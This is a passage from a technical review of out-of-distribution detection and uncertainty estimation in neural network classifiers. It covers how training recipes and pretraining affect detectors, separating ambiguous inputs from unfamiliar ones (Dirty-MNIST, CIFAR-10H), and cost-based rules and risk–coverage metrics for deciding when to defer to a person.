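| MixUp | 58% | 40% |
| CutMix | 71% | 59% |
| TorchVision 2 | 78% | 89% |

ReAct, which caps unusually large features, went from very good to almost useless because the new recipes changed how those features are distributed. SCALE, which also reshapes features, declined sharply. Detectors that use distances or broader statistics were more stable. These include nearest-neighbour distance and GRAM, which examines features at several depths of the network.

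SCALE still had the best average rank over all 56 networks, so a detector whose results vary a lot can be a good choice on average. But its results on one recipe poorly predict its results on another. In an analysis of the variation in AUROC, the particular pairing of network and detector accounted for 21%, the choice of network alone for 10%, and the choice of detector alone for 7%.

Small logits do not necessarily harm detection, since logit normalisation also stops the logits from growing during training and it improved far OOD detection in the OpenOOD benchmark. Underconfidence is not the whole explanation either, since a third timm recipe, D, had a calibration error of only 3% but an average AUROC of 0.835. The study also cannot separate the effects of the many ingredients in the longer recipes.

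The results may not carry over fully to other architectures. Krumpl and colleagues tested four vision transformers trained only on the 1,000 known classes, which were more accurate than the ResNets but no better at detection. This fits the worry that transformers in earlier studies benefited from training on the OOD classes, though four networks are too few to settle it.

### Correct and incorrect predictions

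Higher accuracy can also raise AUROC without making the network better at recognising unfamiliar pictures. Softmax confidence tends to be low on pictures that the network misclassifies, so a detector that uses it easily mistakes them for OOD inputs. A more accurate network misclassifies fewer pictures in its ID test set.

If *a* is the accuracy, the overall AUROC is a weighted average:

AUROC = a × AUROC(correct) + (1 − a) × AUROC(incorrect)

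The first term compares OOD inputs with ID inputs that the network classifies correctly, and the second compares OOD inputs with ID inputs that it misclassifies. Krumpl and colleagues measured both terms, as well as how well each score separates correct predictions from incorrect ones.

| Score | Correct ID against OOD | Incorrect ID against OOD | Correct against incorrect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | 0.907 | 0.677 | 0.848 |
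| Nearest-neighbour distance | 0.891 | 0.840 | 0.632 |
| GRAM | 0.897 | 0.897 | 0.500 |

With these figures, raising accuracy from 76% to 80% would increase the AUROC of softmax confidence from 0.852 to 0.861, even if the network became no better at judging any particular type of picture. GRAM would not improve. A method that lowers accuracy by one point would reduce the AUROC of softmax confidence by about 0.002, much less than the differences between methods.

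This effect cannot explain the whole relationship between accuracy and detection. The AUROC rises and then declines for both correct and incorrect predictions, and networks with a high AUROC on one group also tend to have a high AUROC on the other. For networks trained with MixUp or CutMix, the two AUROCs were almost equal.

In the table, GRAM is the best of the three scores at separating a network's mistakes from unfamiliar pictures, but it cannot separate those mistakes from correct predictions. Someone who wants to catch both mistakes and unfamiliar inputs may need to use both GRAM and softmax confidence.

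### Pretraining can improve both

A classifier does not necessarily learn features that would reveal an unknown class. Li and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on three CIFAR-10 classes (aeroplanes, cats and lorries) and tested it on dogs. Dogs share most of the features that separate cats from aeroplanes and lorries, and Mahalanobis distance detected them with an AUROC of only 0.537. Better accuracy on the three classes might not have helped, because the task never requires the network to distinguish a cat from a dog.

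Pretraining, or training on a larger dataset before the main task, can supply the missing features. Charpentier and colleagues compared several kinds of pretraining for DUE, the method that uses a Gaussian process with inducing points. They used a ResNet-50 throughout, with CIFAR-100 as the main task. The detection scores, out of 100, are averages over five OOD sets.

| Pretraining data | Accuracy | OOD detection |
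|---|---|---|
| None | 72.4% | 80.0 |
| 10% of CIFAR-100 | 63.9% | 72.4 |
| All of CIFAR-100 | 76.4% | 81.7 |
| All of CIFAR-100, with strong noise | 72.1% | 74.9 |
| ImageNet | 82.4% | 90.2 |

ImageNet pretraining raised accuracy and detection by about ten points each, far more than any method in this literature typically loses on one to gain on the other. It also helped NatPN, the density-based method tested, raising its accuracy from 78.5% to 84.2% and detection with its epistemic score from 85.8 to 89.1. However, the pictures in STL-10, one of the five OOD sets, come from ImageNet, so the pretrained networks had probably seen some of them.

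Poor pretraining made networks worse at detecting unfamiliar inputs. Pretraining on only a tenth of CIFAR-100 lowered both accuracy and detection, perhaps because the network learned features that were hard to improve later. Pretraining on noisy images reduced detection by five points but left accuracy almost unchanged.

Newer architectures improved accuracy without a matching gain in detection. With ImageNet pretraining, replacing the ResNet-50 with Swin, a type of vision transformer, raised DUE's accuracy from 82.4% to 86.9%. Its detection score hardly changed, going from 90.2 to 89.9.

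Much larger pretrained models can detect unfamiliar inputs without fine-tuning. In *Scaling Pretrained Representations Enables Label-Free Out-of-Distribution Detection Without Fine-Tuning*, Barkley, Culbertson and Fridovich-Keil (2026) took features from frozen models, including DINO image models and Qwen3 language models, and fitted detectors to unlabelled in-distribution data.

One detector was Mahalanobis distance with a single average for all the training data instead of one per class. The other, ReSCOPED, trains a small generative model on the features and computes

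T(z) = ‖s(z)‖² / κ(z)

where s is the slope of the log density at the features z, and κ measures how sharply the density curves there. For a standard Gaussian in *d* dimensions, this is simply ‖z‖²/d. With 1,000 features, a typical point has a squared length of about 1,000, so T is close to 1. At the exact centre T is 0, which correctly marks that point as unusual even though the density is highest there. ReSCOPED flags inputs whose value of T is rare in the training data.

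With the large version of DINOv3, ReSCOPED separated CIFAR-100 from CIFAR-10 with an AUROC of 0.943. On the same pair, the softmax network and the ten-network ensemble in the 2022 SNGP experiments reached 0.795 and 0.814. Those networks learned from CIFAR-100 alone, so most of the gap probably comes from DINOv3's features rather than from ReSCOPED. Barkley and colleagues found that the difference between their two detectors nearly disappeared as the models grew.

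Both detectors also improved on language inputs as the Qwen3 model grew from 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, in tests that included chatbot requests of unknown types. On the 4-billion-parameter model, ReSCOPED added only 5.4 milliseconds per input, so a system could check a request before the model starts to write a reply. With BERT, an older and weaker language model, which detector did better depended on the dataset.

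A detector of this kind cannot change the predictions of the model it monitors. But freezing a model only to keep the detector working could sacrifice accuracy if fine-tuning would have improved the model. The detector also only has to recognise that CIFAR-10 images differ from CIFAR-100. DINOv3 has very likely seen many pictures of the kinds of objects in CIFAR-10, so these results are weaker evidence about detecting objects that the pretrained model has never encountered.

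### Changing one network

A correlation across networks does not reveal what will happen to one network after one change. For that, the comparison has to keep everything else fixed. Comparisons of this kind show every combination of gains and losses:

| Change | Accuracy | Detection |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet pretraining for DUE | 72.4% → 82.4% | Score 80.0 → 90.2 |
| CutMix for a ResNet-50 | 76.2% → 78.6% | False-positive rate of the largest logit 31% → 71% |
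| Gradient penalty for DUQ | 94.2% → 93.2% | AUROC 0.861 → 0.927 |
| Strong adversarial training for a ResNet-50 | 75.9% → 56.2% | AUROC 0.889 → about 0.74 |

The 525-network study also included pairs of networks that differed in only one part of their training. Knowledge distillation, in which one network learns to copy another's outputs, improved detection most on the harder OOD sets. Pretraining on the larger ImageNet collection helped more on the easiest ones, although it exposed the networks to the OOD classes.

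A very large loss of accuracy is still a warning sign, as it was for ARPL, CSI and UDG in the OpenOOD benchmark, but a loss of one or two points is much weaker evidence of poor detection. Between the weakest and strongest adversarial training in the table, AUROC fell by about 0.007 for each point of accuracy lost. At that rate, DUQ's gradient penalty would have lowered its AUROC by 0.007, but the AUROC rose by 0.066.

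A small loss of accuracy does not guarantee better detection either. On the larger network that Mukhoti's group used, DUQ lost accuracy and detected none of the out-of-distribution sets better than softmax did.

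## Ambiguous inputs and the limits of test accuracy

Test accuracy measures how often predictions match a single label per image, even when an image could reasonably have two. A model that detects such ambiguous images can be more useful than a slightly more accurate one that does not. But ordinary softmax networks already detect ambiguity fairly well, so this ability alone is rarely a good reason to accept lower accuracy.

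### The accuracy ceiling

Suppose a test set has 1,000 images, and 100 of them are scrawls that half of all readers would call a 3 and the other half an 8. On those 100, even a perfect classifier would match the recorded label only half the time, on average. Its expected score is 900 + 50 = 950 correct answers, so no classifier can have an expected accuracy above 95%.

Suppose two models may each defer 100 images to a person. Model A gives the ambiguous images its highest uncertainty scores, while model B's scores are uninformative.

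| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Test accuracy | 93% | 94% |
| Expected errors on the 100 ambiguous images | 50 | 50 |
| Errors on the other 900 | 20 | 10 |
| Images deferred | The 100 ambiguous ones | 100 at random |
| Accuracy after deferral | 97.8% | 94% |

Model A is the better choice here because of its uncertainty score, despite its lower accuracy. Model B makes fewer mistakes on the clear images and would reach 98.9% accuracy after deferral if it had a good uncertainty score. If a developer can add such a score to model B without retraining it, they have no reason to give up its extra percentage point of accuracy.

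The one-point gap could also be due to chance. If the two models' predictions on the ambiguous images are random and independent, they differ on about 50 of those images, and the difference in their number of correct predictions has a standard deviation of about seven images, or 0.7 points.

### Estimating the ceiling from human labels

The Bayes error is the lowest error rate that any classifier could achieve. For two classes, it is the average over all images of

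min(η, 1 − η)

where η is the probability that the image belongs to the first class. This is 0 for a clear image and 0.5 for an even split, so the example above has a Bayes error of 0.1 × 0.5, or 5%.

One label per image is not enough to estimate the accuracy ceiling, because the estimate of η is always 0 or 1 and the estimated Bayes error is therefore zero. With two labels per image, the labels for an evenly split image agree half the time by chance, so the estimated error is 2.5% instead of the true 5%. In *Practical estimation of the optimal classification error with soft labels and calibration*, Ushio, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025) prove that such estimates are never too high on average. They also show that about 50 labels per image are enough to keep the shortfall below 0.3 points on a two-class version of CIFAR-10.

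The CIFAR-10H dataset contains about 50 human labels for each of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images, which Peterson, Battleday and colleagues collected for *Human uncertainty makes classification more robust* (2019). According to *Bayesian Neural Networks with Soft Evidence* (2020), an image's most popular label gets 95.44% of the votes on average. A classifier that always picked that label would therefore agree with a randomly chosen annotator at the same rate.

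Networks can exceed this limit on CIFAR-10. The softmax network in the experiments by Mukhoti's group reached 95.98% accuracy on the official labels. Ushio and colleagues cite a vision transformer that misclassified only 0.05% of the images in the two-class version, well below the Bayes error estimated from human votes. They attribute the gap to how the labels were made. The original CIFAR-10 images came from web searches for each class name and were shrunk afterwards, whereas the CIFAR-10H annotators saw only the 32 by 32 pixel versions. Part of the annotators' disagreement reflects what people cannot make out at that size, and a network may pick up cues that people miss.

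Votes can also hide doubt. If ten people are each 60% sure that a blurred animal is a cat, they will all vote for cat, and the image will look unambiguous. In *Ambiguous Images With Human Judgments for Robust Visual Event Classification*, Sanders, Kriz and colleagues (2022) avoided this by asking for confidence directly. They took 12,000 frames from online videos of events such as weddings and birthday parties. For 1,800 of these, annotators rated from 0 to 100% how confident they were that the frame showed a given event.

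These ratings are noisy too. The correlation between different annotators was 0.67. When five of them rated some of the same images again five months later, their new scores correlated at 0.79 with their old ones. We can't expect a model's uncertainty to match human ratings much more closely than annotators match their own earlier ratings.

### Scoring against the whole label distribution

With several labels per image, a researcher can test whether a model's probabilities match the way people's answers split. Suppose 60% of annotators call an image a cat and 40% a dog. One model predicts 60% cat, and another predicts 99% cat. If the recorded label is cat, both predictions are correct and the models score the same on accuracy. Using natural logarithms, the average log loss over the annotators' labels is 0.67 for the first model and 1.85 for the second, so the first does better on this measure.

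*Loss-Shift Transfer via Bayes Quotients* (2026) uses CIFAR-10H to compare two ideal predictors that accuracy cannot distinguish. One outputs the exact distribution of human labels for each image. The other is given only the majority label and outputs the average distribution over all images with that label. Both are 100% accurate against the majority label, but the second has a considerably higher log loss.

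| Predictor | Accuracy against majority label | Log loss against human labels |
|---|---|---|
| Exact human distribution | 100% | 0.147 |
| Average distribution for the majority label | 100% | 0.243 |
| Network trained on human distributions | 76.5% | 0.769 |
| Network trained on majority labels, then fine-tuned on human distributions | 75.3% | 0.870 |
| Network trained on majority labels, with a new output layer | 70.1% | 0.936 |
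| Network trained on majority labels, with temperature scaling | 67.4% | 0.994 |

The networks are weak because they were trained on only part of the 10,000 test images, and their accuracies vary too much between runs to rank reliably. But training on human distributions gave the lowest log loss with no sign of lower accuracy. Temperature scaling did not help, which makes sense because a single constant cannot lower a network's confidence on some images while raising it on others.

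Calibration error can also fail to reveal the problem. The same paper includes a synthetic task in which one factor determines which of two labels is more likely and another sets that label's probability, from 55% to 95%. A predictor that uses both factors is right 75% of the time and has a log loss of 0.504. A predictor that uses only the first always gives the more likely label a probability of 75%. It is equally accurate and has a slightly lower calibration error (0.004 against 0.008), but its log loss is higher, at 0.562. Because it gives 55% and 95% cases the same score, its scores would be useless for deciding which images to defer.

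Peterson and colleagues found that ordinary classifiers did not show human-like uncertainty on CIFAR-10, but that classifiers trained on the human label distributions did. This training also improved generalisation to unfamiliar test sets. Collecting 50 labels per image is expensive, but training on them can improve uncertainty estimates without an obvious loss of accuracy.

### Softmax entropy already detects ambiguity

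A softmax network can learn ambiguity from one label per image if it is trained on enough similar images. If half the scrawls of a certain shape are labeled 3 and half are labeled 8, cross-entropy is lowest when the network gives each label a probability of 50%. Its output then has high entropy for those scrawls, without any special uncertainty method.

Weiss, García Gómez and Tonella (2022), in *Generating and Detecting True Ambiguity*, tested this on images they had deliberately made ambiguous, because standard test sets contain too few such images. Among the 300 MNIST test digits with the highest entropy, they judged only 18 potentially ambiguous. The rest were malformed, or were clear digits that were hard for the network to classify, so high entropy on an ordinary test set often has causes other than ambiguity.

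To make ambiguous images, the researchers trained autoencoders, networks that compress an image into a few numbers and then reconstruct it. Each autoencoder learned only two classes, such as 3 and 8, and training separated these into two clusters with a gap between them. Reconstructing a point from the gap often gives an image with features of both classes. Another part of the network estimated the probability of each class, and for the test set they kept only images whose two probabilities differed by at most 0.25. They generated 20,000 training and 10,000 test images for both MNIST and FashionMNIST.

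A classifier trained on both ordinary and ambiguous digits had 53% accuracy on the ambiguous ones, close to chance for a choice between two labels. Its top two guesses included the right label 98% of the time. Some of the ambiguous clothing images are less realistic than the digits, because a real object is never halfway between a shoe and a bag.

The group then tested how well 16 scores separated ordinary images from ambiguous ones and from invalid ones. The invalid images showed clothing for the digit classifiers and digits for the clothing classifiers. The table gives AUROCs for six of the scores, averaged over four architectures.

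| Score | Digits, ambiguous | Digits, invalid | Clothing, ambiguous | Clothing, invalid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax entropy | 0.97 | 0.79 | 0.92 | 0.74 |
| MC Dropout, predictive entropy | 0.96 | 0.80 | 0.91 | 0.79 |
| Ensemble of 20, predictive entropy | 0.97 | 0.84 | 0.89 | 0.66 |
| Ensemble of 20, mutual information | 0.84 | 0.88 | 0.57 | 0.70 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.31 | 0.98 | 0.32 | 0.95 |
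| Autoencoder reconstruction error | 0.62 | 1.00 | 0.53 | 0.49 |

On ambiguous images, plain softmax entropy matched or slightly outperformed an ensemble of twenty networks. A method that lowers accuracy would have to score above 0.97 or 0.92 to be worth using for ambiguity alone, and none of the 16 did.

Mahalanobis distance, by contrast, detected invalid images very well, but its AUROC on ambiguous ones was far below 0.5, meaning that it rated them as more typical than ordinary images. The training set contained 20,000 similar images, and generated images probably vary less than real handwriting, which may partly explain this result. The autoencoder's result depended on which images it was trained on. One trained only on digits could not reconstruct clothing, but one trained on clothing could reconstruct simple digits well.

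Adding ambiguous images to the training set also lowered accuracy on ordinary digits slightly, from 97.42% to 96.98%, while accuracy on ordinary clothing was practically unchanged. Weiss and colleagues call this negligible, though errors on the digits rose by about one-sixth.

### Why DUQ confuses ambiguous with unfamiliar

Suppose a scrawl has a mean squared difference of 0.1 from the centroids for both 3 and 8. At DUQ's usual length scale, its kernel value for each is 0.007. A picture of a shoe that is equally far from its nearest centroid gets the same uncertainty score. A person who sees only the score cannot tell whether to choose between two digits or reject the picture.

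Van Amersfoort and colleagues acknowledge having no formal way to distinguish the two cases. They argue that DUQ can still express ambiguity by placing two centroids close together and mapping ambiguous inputs near both. The loss encourages this. If a scrawled digit is labelled 3 half the time and 8 the other half, the loss is lowest when both kernel values are 0.5. In a toy problem with two overlapping clouds of points, DUQ's uncertainty rose in the overlap.

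That requires plenty of ambiguous training examples. Even then, a kernel value of 0.5 would not reliably indicate ambiguity, because the CIFAR-10 version of DUQ also gave middling values to many images of house numbers. Comparing the distances to the two nearest centroids might help, but an unfamiliar image can also be equally far from both.

### Dirty-MNIST

Softmax entropy has a similar problem, because it is high for ambiguous inputs but can also be high for unfamiliar ones. Mukhoti and colleagues built the Dirty-MNIST dataset to show this.

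Ambiguous-MNIST contains 60,000 training and 10,000 test images. An autoencoder trained on MNIST generated each image by decoding a mix of the compressed versions of two different digits. The labels were sampled from the predicted probabilities of an ensemble of digit classifiers. Filtering by the ensemble's mutual information removed images that resembled no digit. Dirty-MNIST combines Ambiguous-MNIST with ordinary MNIST in equal parts.

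The group trained three networks on Dirty-MNIST and used FashionMNIST as the out-of-distribution set. DDU's feature density separated the two datasets almost perfectly, but only on the network with residual connections and spectral normalisation.

| Network | AUROC, softmax entropy | AUROC, feature density |
|---|---|---|
| LeNet (a small early image network) | 0.842 | 0.714 |
| VGG-16 | 0.840 | 0.890 |
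| ResNet-18 with spectral normalisation | 0.830 | 0.999 |

Half of the in-distribution test images came from Ambiguous-MNIST. If entropy had separated clothing perfectly from the clean digits, an overall AUROC of 0.83 would mean an AUROC of only 0.66 for separating clothing from the ambiguous digits.

The entropy of a single network is also inconsistent on unfamiliar inputs. Suppose one network is 99% sure that a picture of a shoe is a 3, and another is 99% sure that it is an 8. Their average prediction is split evenly between the two digits and has an entropy of 1 bit, but each network's own prediction has an entropy of only 0.08 bits. For an ambiguous scrawl, both networks give each of the two digits a 50% probability, so each has an entropy of 1 bit. The networks' disagreement shows that the shoe is unfamiliar, but based on one network's entropy alone, it would appear to be one of the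 clearest digits in the test set.

Mukhoti's group proves a general version of this. If an ensemble has the same entropy on two inputs but its members disagree more about the first, at least one member must have lower entropy on the first than on the second. A developer who trains only one network can't know in advance whether it will behave like that member.

Standard benchmarks mostly hide the problem because few of their ID test images are ambiguous, so high entropy usually does mean an unfamiliar input. Mukhoti and colleagues list ten papers on detection or uncertainty, none of which examined whether ambiguous ID images affected the results.

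The group also checked whether the scores behave as their definitions require when the training set grows. On CIFAR-10, an ensemble's average mutual information fell from 0.457 with a tenth of the training data to 0.048 with all of it. The average softmax entropy fell much less, from 0.319 to 0.275. This is expected if mutual information measures a lack of data and entropy mostly measures ambiguity.

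### Choosing which images to label

Confusing ambiguity with unfamiliarity is especially wasteful in active learning, where a model repeatedly chooses which images a person should label next. It can lead the model to select illegible digits, which a person can label little better than by guessing, instead of unfamiliar digits whose labels would teach it something new.

Mukhoti and colleagues tested this with a pool of 1,000 clean digits and 60,000 ambiguous ones. They trained each model on 20 labelled digits, then repeatedly added labels for the five images it was most uncertain about and retrained it, until it had 300 labels. DDU, which measured uncertainty by feature density, reached 70% accuracy with 240 labels. The softmax network, which used entropy, peaked at 50%.

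DDU also clearly outperformed DUQ, SNGP and the feature density of VGG-16. An ensemble of three models did well when it chose images by mutual information, but did worse than DDU when it used predictive entropy.

The gap was smaller when the pool contained only clean digits. DDU needed 160 labels to reach 90% accuracy, and the softmax network needed 245. The ensemble needed 155 with mutual information and 185 with predictive entropy.

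Few real datasets have 60 ambiguous images for every clean one. Weiss and colleagues also criticise how the ambiguous digits were made. Filtering images by an uncertainty score makes the dataset a circular test of such scores. The filter here removed images on which an ensemble disagreed, which probably favours choosing by mutual information, though it is less clear that it favours DDU's density.

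They also found that 37% of the supposedly ambiguous images had unambiguous labels. Some of these may be mildly ambiguous images whose few sampled labels happened to agree. Either way, the pool was probably easier than the 60-to-1 ratio suggests, yet the softmax network still did badly.

### Separating the two kinds of uncertainty on photographs

The clean separation on Dirty-MNIST did not carry over to a larger benchmark. Mucsányi and colleagues tested 18 methods on ImageNet with a ResNet-50. They also tested DUQ, but on CIFAR-10, because it had memory and stability problems on ImageNet. Twelve of the methods produce a range of predictions for each image, so the usual entropy formula can split their uncertainty into aleatoric and epistemic parts.

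The rank correlation between the two parts was at least 0.78 for all twelve methods on ImageNet, and at least 0.93 for eleven of them on CIFAR-10. Because the two parts mostly rise and fall together, the second adds little information beyond the first.

Some correlation is unavoidable, because ambiguous photographs are relatively rare in ImageNet, so they are also less familiar. The group estimates that this accounts for a correlation of at most 0.45.

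The way total entropy is split into average entropy and mutual information probably adds to it. Suppose two networks disagree by two units about the gap between two classes' logits. If their gaps are −1 and 1, the average entropy is 0.84 bits and the mutual information is 0.16 bits. If the gaps are 3 and 5, these fall to 0.17 and 0.013 bits. Both measures shrink because when the networks confidently favor the same class, each prediction has low entropy and their probabilities differ little.

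The group also compared the scores with the entropy of human labels for ImageNet photographs. Almost all methods had a rank correlation between 0.37 and 0.46. The highest possible correlation is unknown because many photographs have tied label entropies. Still, this range is so narrow that the ability to recognise ambiguity is a weak reason to choose one method over another.

Mahalanobis distance was the exception, with almost no correlation with human disagreement. This makes it useful to combine with an ordinary softmax score, with which its rank correlation was only 0.15. The added score must also detect unfamiliar inputs, as Mahalanobis distance did with the corrupted photographs, because even random numbers would have a low correlation with softmax.

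DDU also pairs a density with a softmax score, but its density was the worst at detecting the corrupted photographs, with an AUROC of 0.675. Mild blur or noise is much harder to detect than an image of clothing among images of digits. Methods also ranked substantially differently on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet in nine of the thirteen tasks, so success on small images is poor evidence that a method will separate the two kinds of uncertainty on other datasets.

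### Newer work on the split

Later researchers mostly agree that the split is unreliable but disagree about what to use instead. Hofman, Sale and Hüllermeier (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Machine Learning*, argue that the measure should match the task. In their experiments, mutual information was best for OOD detection. For deferral, the best measure was total uncertainty computed with the same loss used to evaluate the final predictions.

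For active learning, they recommend an epistemic measure based on right-or-wrong loss. It is the average accuracy that the networks in an ensemble would lose, according to their own probabilities, by using the ensemble's choice instead of their own. Suppose three networks give class A probabilities of 0.9, 0.4 and 0.4, and class B the rest. The ensemble chooses A. The first network loses nothing, and the other two each lose 0.2 because they give B a probability of 0.6. The average loss is 0.13. If all three prefer the same class, the measure is zero, however much their confidence differs. This may suit active learning because the measure excludes disagreements that would not change a prediction.

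*Position* (2026) points out that in the ImageNet benchmark, the aleatoric part of the entropy split detected OOD inputs better than the epistemic part, contrary to theory and to the findings of Hofman and colleagues. In the CIFAR-10 results from Mukhoti's group, an ensemble's predictive entropy was slightly better than its mutual information against SVHN and CIFAR-100, but slightly worse against Tiny-ImageNet. Which measure works best may depend on how many of the familiar images are ambiguous. *Rethinking Uncertainty Quantification and Entanglement in Image Segmentation* (2026) notes that the aleatoric and epistemic parts are often coupled in practice, and that the best measure for a task may not be the theoretically recommended one.

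Disagreement also misses any mistake that all the networks share. Wizgall, Tirpitz and Seiler (2026), in *A Ground-Truth Framework for Uncertainty Disentanglement with Posterior Risk*, compared methods' uncertainty estimates with known true levels and found that most methods missed this shared error. SNGP was one of the two methods whose estimates came closest to the true levels, which is somewhat surprising because Mukhoti's group had argued that SNGP cannot separate the two kinds of uncertainty.

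A more direct solution is to train the two estimates separately. *Structural Separation of Epistemic and Aleatoric Uncertainty across Supervised Latent Variable Models* (2026) gives each estimate its own parameters and trains one to predict error that more training could reduce and the other to predict persistent disagreement about the label. On five benchmarks with ambiguous examples, this substantially reduced the correlation between the two estimates and preserved predictive performance. The approach needs training data that records ambiguity, such as several annotators' labels for each example, so its main drawback is likely to be the extra annotation rather than a loss of accuracy.

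## When better detection is worth lower accuracy

Whether a less accurate classifier with better detection is the better choice depends on how often unfamiliar inputs turn up and how much harm each kind of mistake does. A short calculation combines these into a break-even point, but benchmarks rarely include the numbers required.

### The break-even rule

Suppose a system answers when its uncertainty score is below a threshold and otherwise defers to a person. Four rates describe what happens to its inputs:

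- *p* is the share of inputs that are OOD.
- *b* is the share of ID inputs that the system accepts, meaning that it answers them itself.
- *e* is the error rate among those accepted ID inputs.
- *f* is the share of OOD inputs that the system accepts.

A wrong answer on an ID input costs c_e, an accepted OOD input costs c_o, and a deferral costs c_r. Right answers cost nothing. The average cost per input is then

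(1 − p) × [b e c_e + (1 − b) c_r] + p × [f c_o + (1 − f) c_r]

Now take an accurate model and a less accurate one that detects OOD inputs better, and set their thresholds so that both accept the same share *b* of ID inputs. The cost of deferring ID inputs is the same for both and cancels. Let Δe be the increase in *e* from choosing the less accurate model, and Δf the reduction in *f*. Every OOD input that it defers instead of accepting saves c_o − c_r, since somebody still has to deal with the input. The less accurate model is cheaper overall if

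p × Δf × (c_o − c_r) > (1 − p) × b × Δe × c_e

Suppose both models accept 95% of ID inputs, but the less accurate model's error rate on those inputs is one percentage point higher and the share of OOD inputs it accepts is ten percentage points lower. The penalty is 1 for a wrong answer and 0.1 for a deferral. If accepting an OOD input is as bad as any other wrong answer (c_o = 1), the condition becomes 0.09p > 0.0095(1 − p), so the less accurate model is better only if more than about 9.5% of inputs are OOD. If accepting an OOD input is ten times as bad, the break-even share drops to about 1%.

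On 10,000 inputs, 100 of them OOD, the less accurate model gives about 94 more wrong answers on ID inputs and accepts 10 fewer OOD inputs. It is the better choice only if accepting an OOD input does, on average, more than about nine times as much harm as a wrong answer on an ID input.

| Cost of accepting an OOD input | Break-even *p* if Δf is 10 points | Break-even *p* if Δf is 2 points |
|---|---|---|
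| 1 | 9.5% | 35% |
| 10 | 1.0% | 4.6% |
| 100 | 0.1% | 0.5% |

A single penalty for all wrong answers can be too crude. In retinal screening, missing a disease that threatens someone's sight is much worse than sending a healthy person to a doctor. Filos and colleagues therefore also compared their models with a British health service recommendation of 85% sensitivity (the share of diseased eyes that the test catches) and 80% specificity (the share of healthy eyes that it clears). Two models with the same *e* can differ in both sensitivity and specificity.

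### Why accuracy and AUROC are not enough

Test accuracy reflects errors on all ID inputs, but *e* includes only errors on inputs that pass the threshold. Suppose that, out of 100 ID inputs, the accurate model misclassifies six, the other model misclassifies seven, and each defers five. If the accurate model's deferrals include two of its errors and the other model's include three, each is left with four errors among the 95 inputs it accepts. Δe is then zero, despite the one-point gap in test accuracy. Δe could also be larger than the accuracy gap, because a good OOD detector may be bad at detecting the classifier's own mistakes, as Mahalanobis distance was on ImageNet.

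AUROC is no better as a substitute for *f*, because it averages over all thresholds. Suppose a detector scores 80% of OOD inputs above every ID input and scores the other 20% just like ID inputs. Its AUROC is 0.9. At b = 0.95, the threshold accepts 95% of ID inputs and 95% of that remaining fifth of OOD inputs, so *f* is 19%. A second detector that scores every OOD input just above 90% of ID inputs also has an AUROC of 0.9, but at the same b it accepts every OOD input, so *f* is 100%.

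A model can even have the best AUROC and the highest error rate on accepted inputs. Franc, Prusa and Paplham (2023), in *Reject option models comprising out-of-distribution detection*, showed this with one-dimensional inputs from three overlapping classes and OOD inputs concentrated around the centre of one class. All their systems used the same best possible classifier and differed only in their uncertainty scores. Each had to accept at least 70% of ID inputs and at most 20% of OOD inputs.

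| Score | AUROC | Error rate on accepted ID inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Best possible OOD detector | 0.88 | 15.7% |
| Fixed mixture of OOD score and risk of error | 0.86 | 14.3% |
| Mixture with a freely chosen weight | 0.88 | 13.3% |
| Risk of error alone | 0.76 | Could not meet both limits |

Test accuracy was identical in all four rows, so nobody could have chosen between them on that basis either.

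### Risk–coverage curves

A risk–coverage curve shows every combination of *b* and *e* possible for a model on ID inputs. Coverage is the share of inputs that the model accepts. *A Novel Characterization of the Population Area Under the Risk Coverage Curve* (2024) defines selective risk as the expected loss from accepted inputs divided by coverage. If a model accepts 950 out of 1,000 inputs and gets 40 of them wrong, its coverage is 95% and its selective risk is 40/950, or 4.2%. Someone who plans to run a system at 95% coverage can read *e* off each model's curve at that point.

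Researchers often summarise the curve by its area, AURC, which is the selective risk averaged over all levels of coverage. Traub, Bungert and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems*, argue that AURC gives far too much weight to high-confidence mistakes. They propose dividing the number of accepted errors by the number of all inputs, not just the accepted ones, and call the resulting area AUGRC. An example with five predictions, one of them wrong, shows the difference.

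| Position of the error (1 = most confident) | AURC | AUGRC |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.457 | 0.20 |
| 2 | 0.257 | 0.16 |
| 3 | 0.157 | 0.12 |
| 4 | 0.090 | 0.08 |
| 5 | 0.040 | 0.04 |

Moving the error down one place improves AUGRC by 0.04 wherever the error is ranked, but it improves AURC by 0.20 at the top of the ranking and 0.05 at the bottom. Traub and colleagues found that switching from AURC to AUGRC substantially changed the ranking of 13 uncertainty scores on five of the six datasets they tested.

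AUGRC also gives a simple exchange rate between accuracy and misclassification detection. For a large test set, with accuracy *a* and a misclassification AUROC of *A*, it equals

a(1 − a)(1 − A) + (1 − a)²/2

A model with 94% accuracy and an AUROC of 0.90 has an AUGRC of 0.0074. If its accuracy falls to 93%, its AUROC has to rise to about 0.923 to keep the same AUGRC. That increase is hard to achieve for methods whose main strength is detecting OOD inputs.

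Both areas weight every level of coverage equally, including levels at which a person would have to handle nine inputs out of ten. They are useful for comparing methods in general, but for a particular system, the error rate at the planned coverage is more informative.

### DUQ on mixed test sets

Van Amersfoort and colleagues tested DUQ on a task that includes both kinds of mistake. They mixed the FashionMNIST and MNIST test sets, removed different shares of the images, starting with the most uncertain, and measured accuracy on the rest. Every prediction on an MNIST digit counted as wrong. They compared DUQ with an ensemble of softmax networks that was 1.2 points more accurate on FashionMNIST alone.

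DUQ did better than the ensemble on the FashionMNIST mixture. On CIFAR-10 mixed with house numbers from SVHN, DUQ and an ensemble of five performed very similarly, even though the ensemble was two percentage points more accurate on the CIFAR-10 images. A lead in accuracy can disappear once a system also has to handle unfamiliar inputs. But the FashionMNIST result is not evidence that DUQ's method justifies a loss of accuracy, because a single softmax network was no more accurate than DUQ there.

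These mixtures contain far more unfamiliar inputs than most systems would receive. The FashionMNIST mixture is half OOD, and the CIFAR-10 and SVHN mixture is about 72% OOD because SVHN has a much larger test set. A perfect classifier that had to answer every input would be right on only 28% of the second mixture. The OOD images also shrink the ensemble's lead. Before any images are removed, it falls from 1.2 points on FashionMNIST and 2.0 points on CIFAR-10 to about 0.6 points on either mixture.

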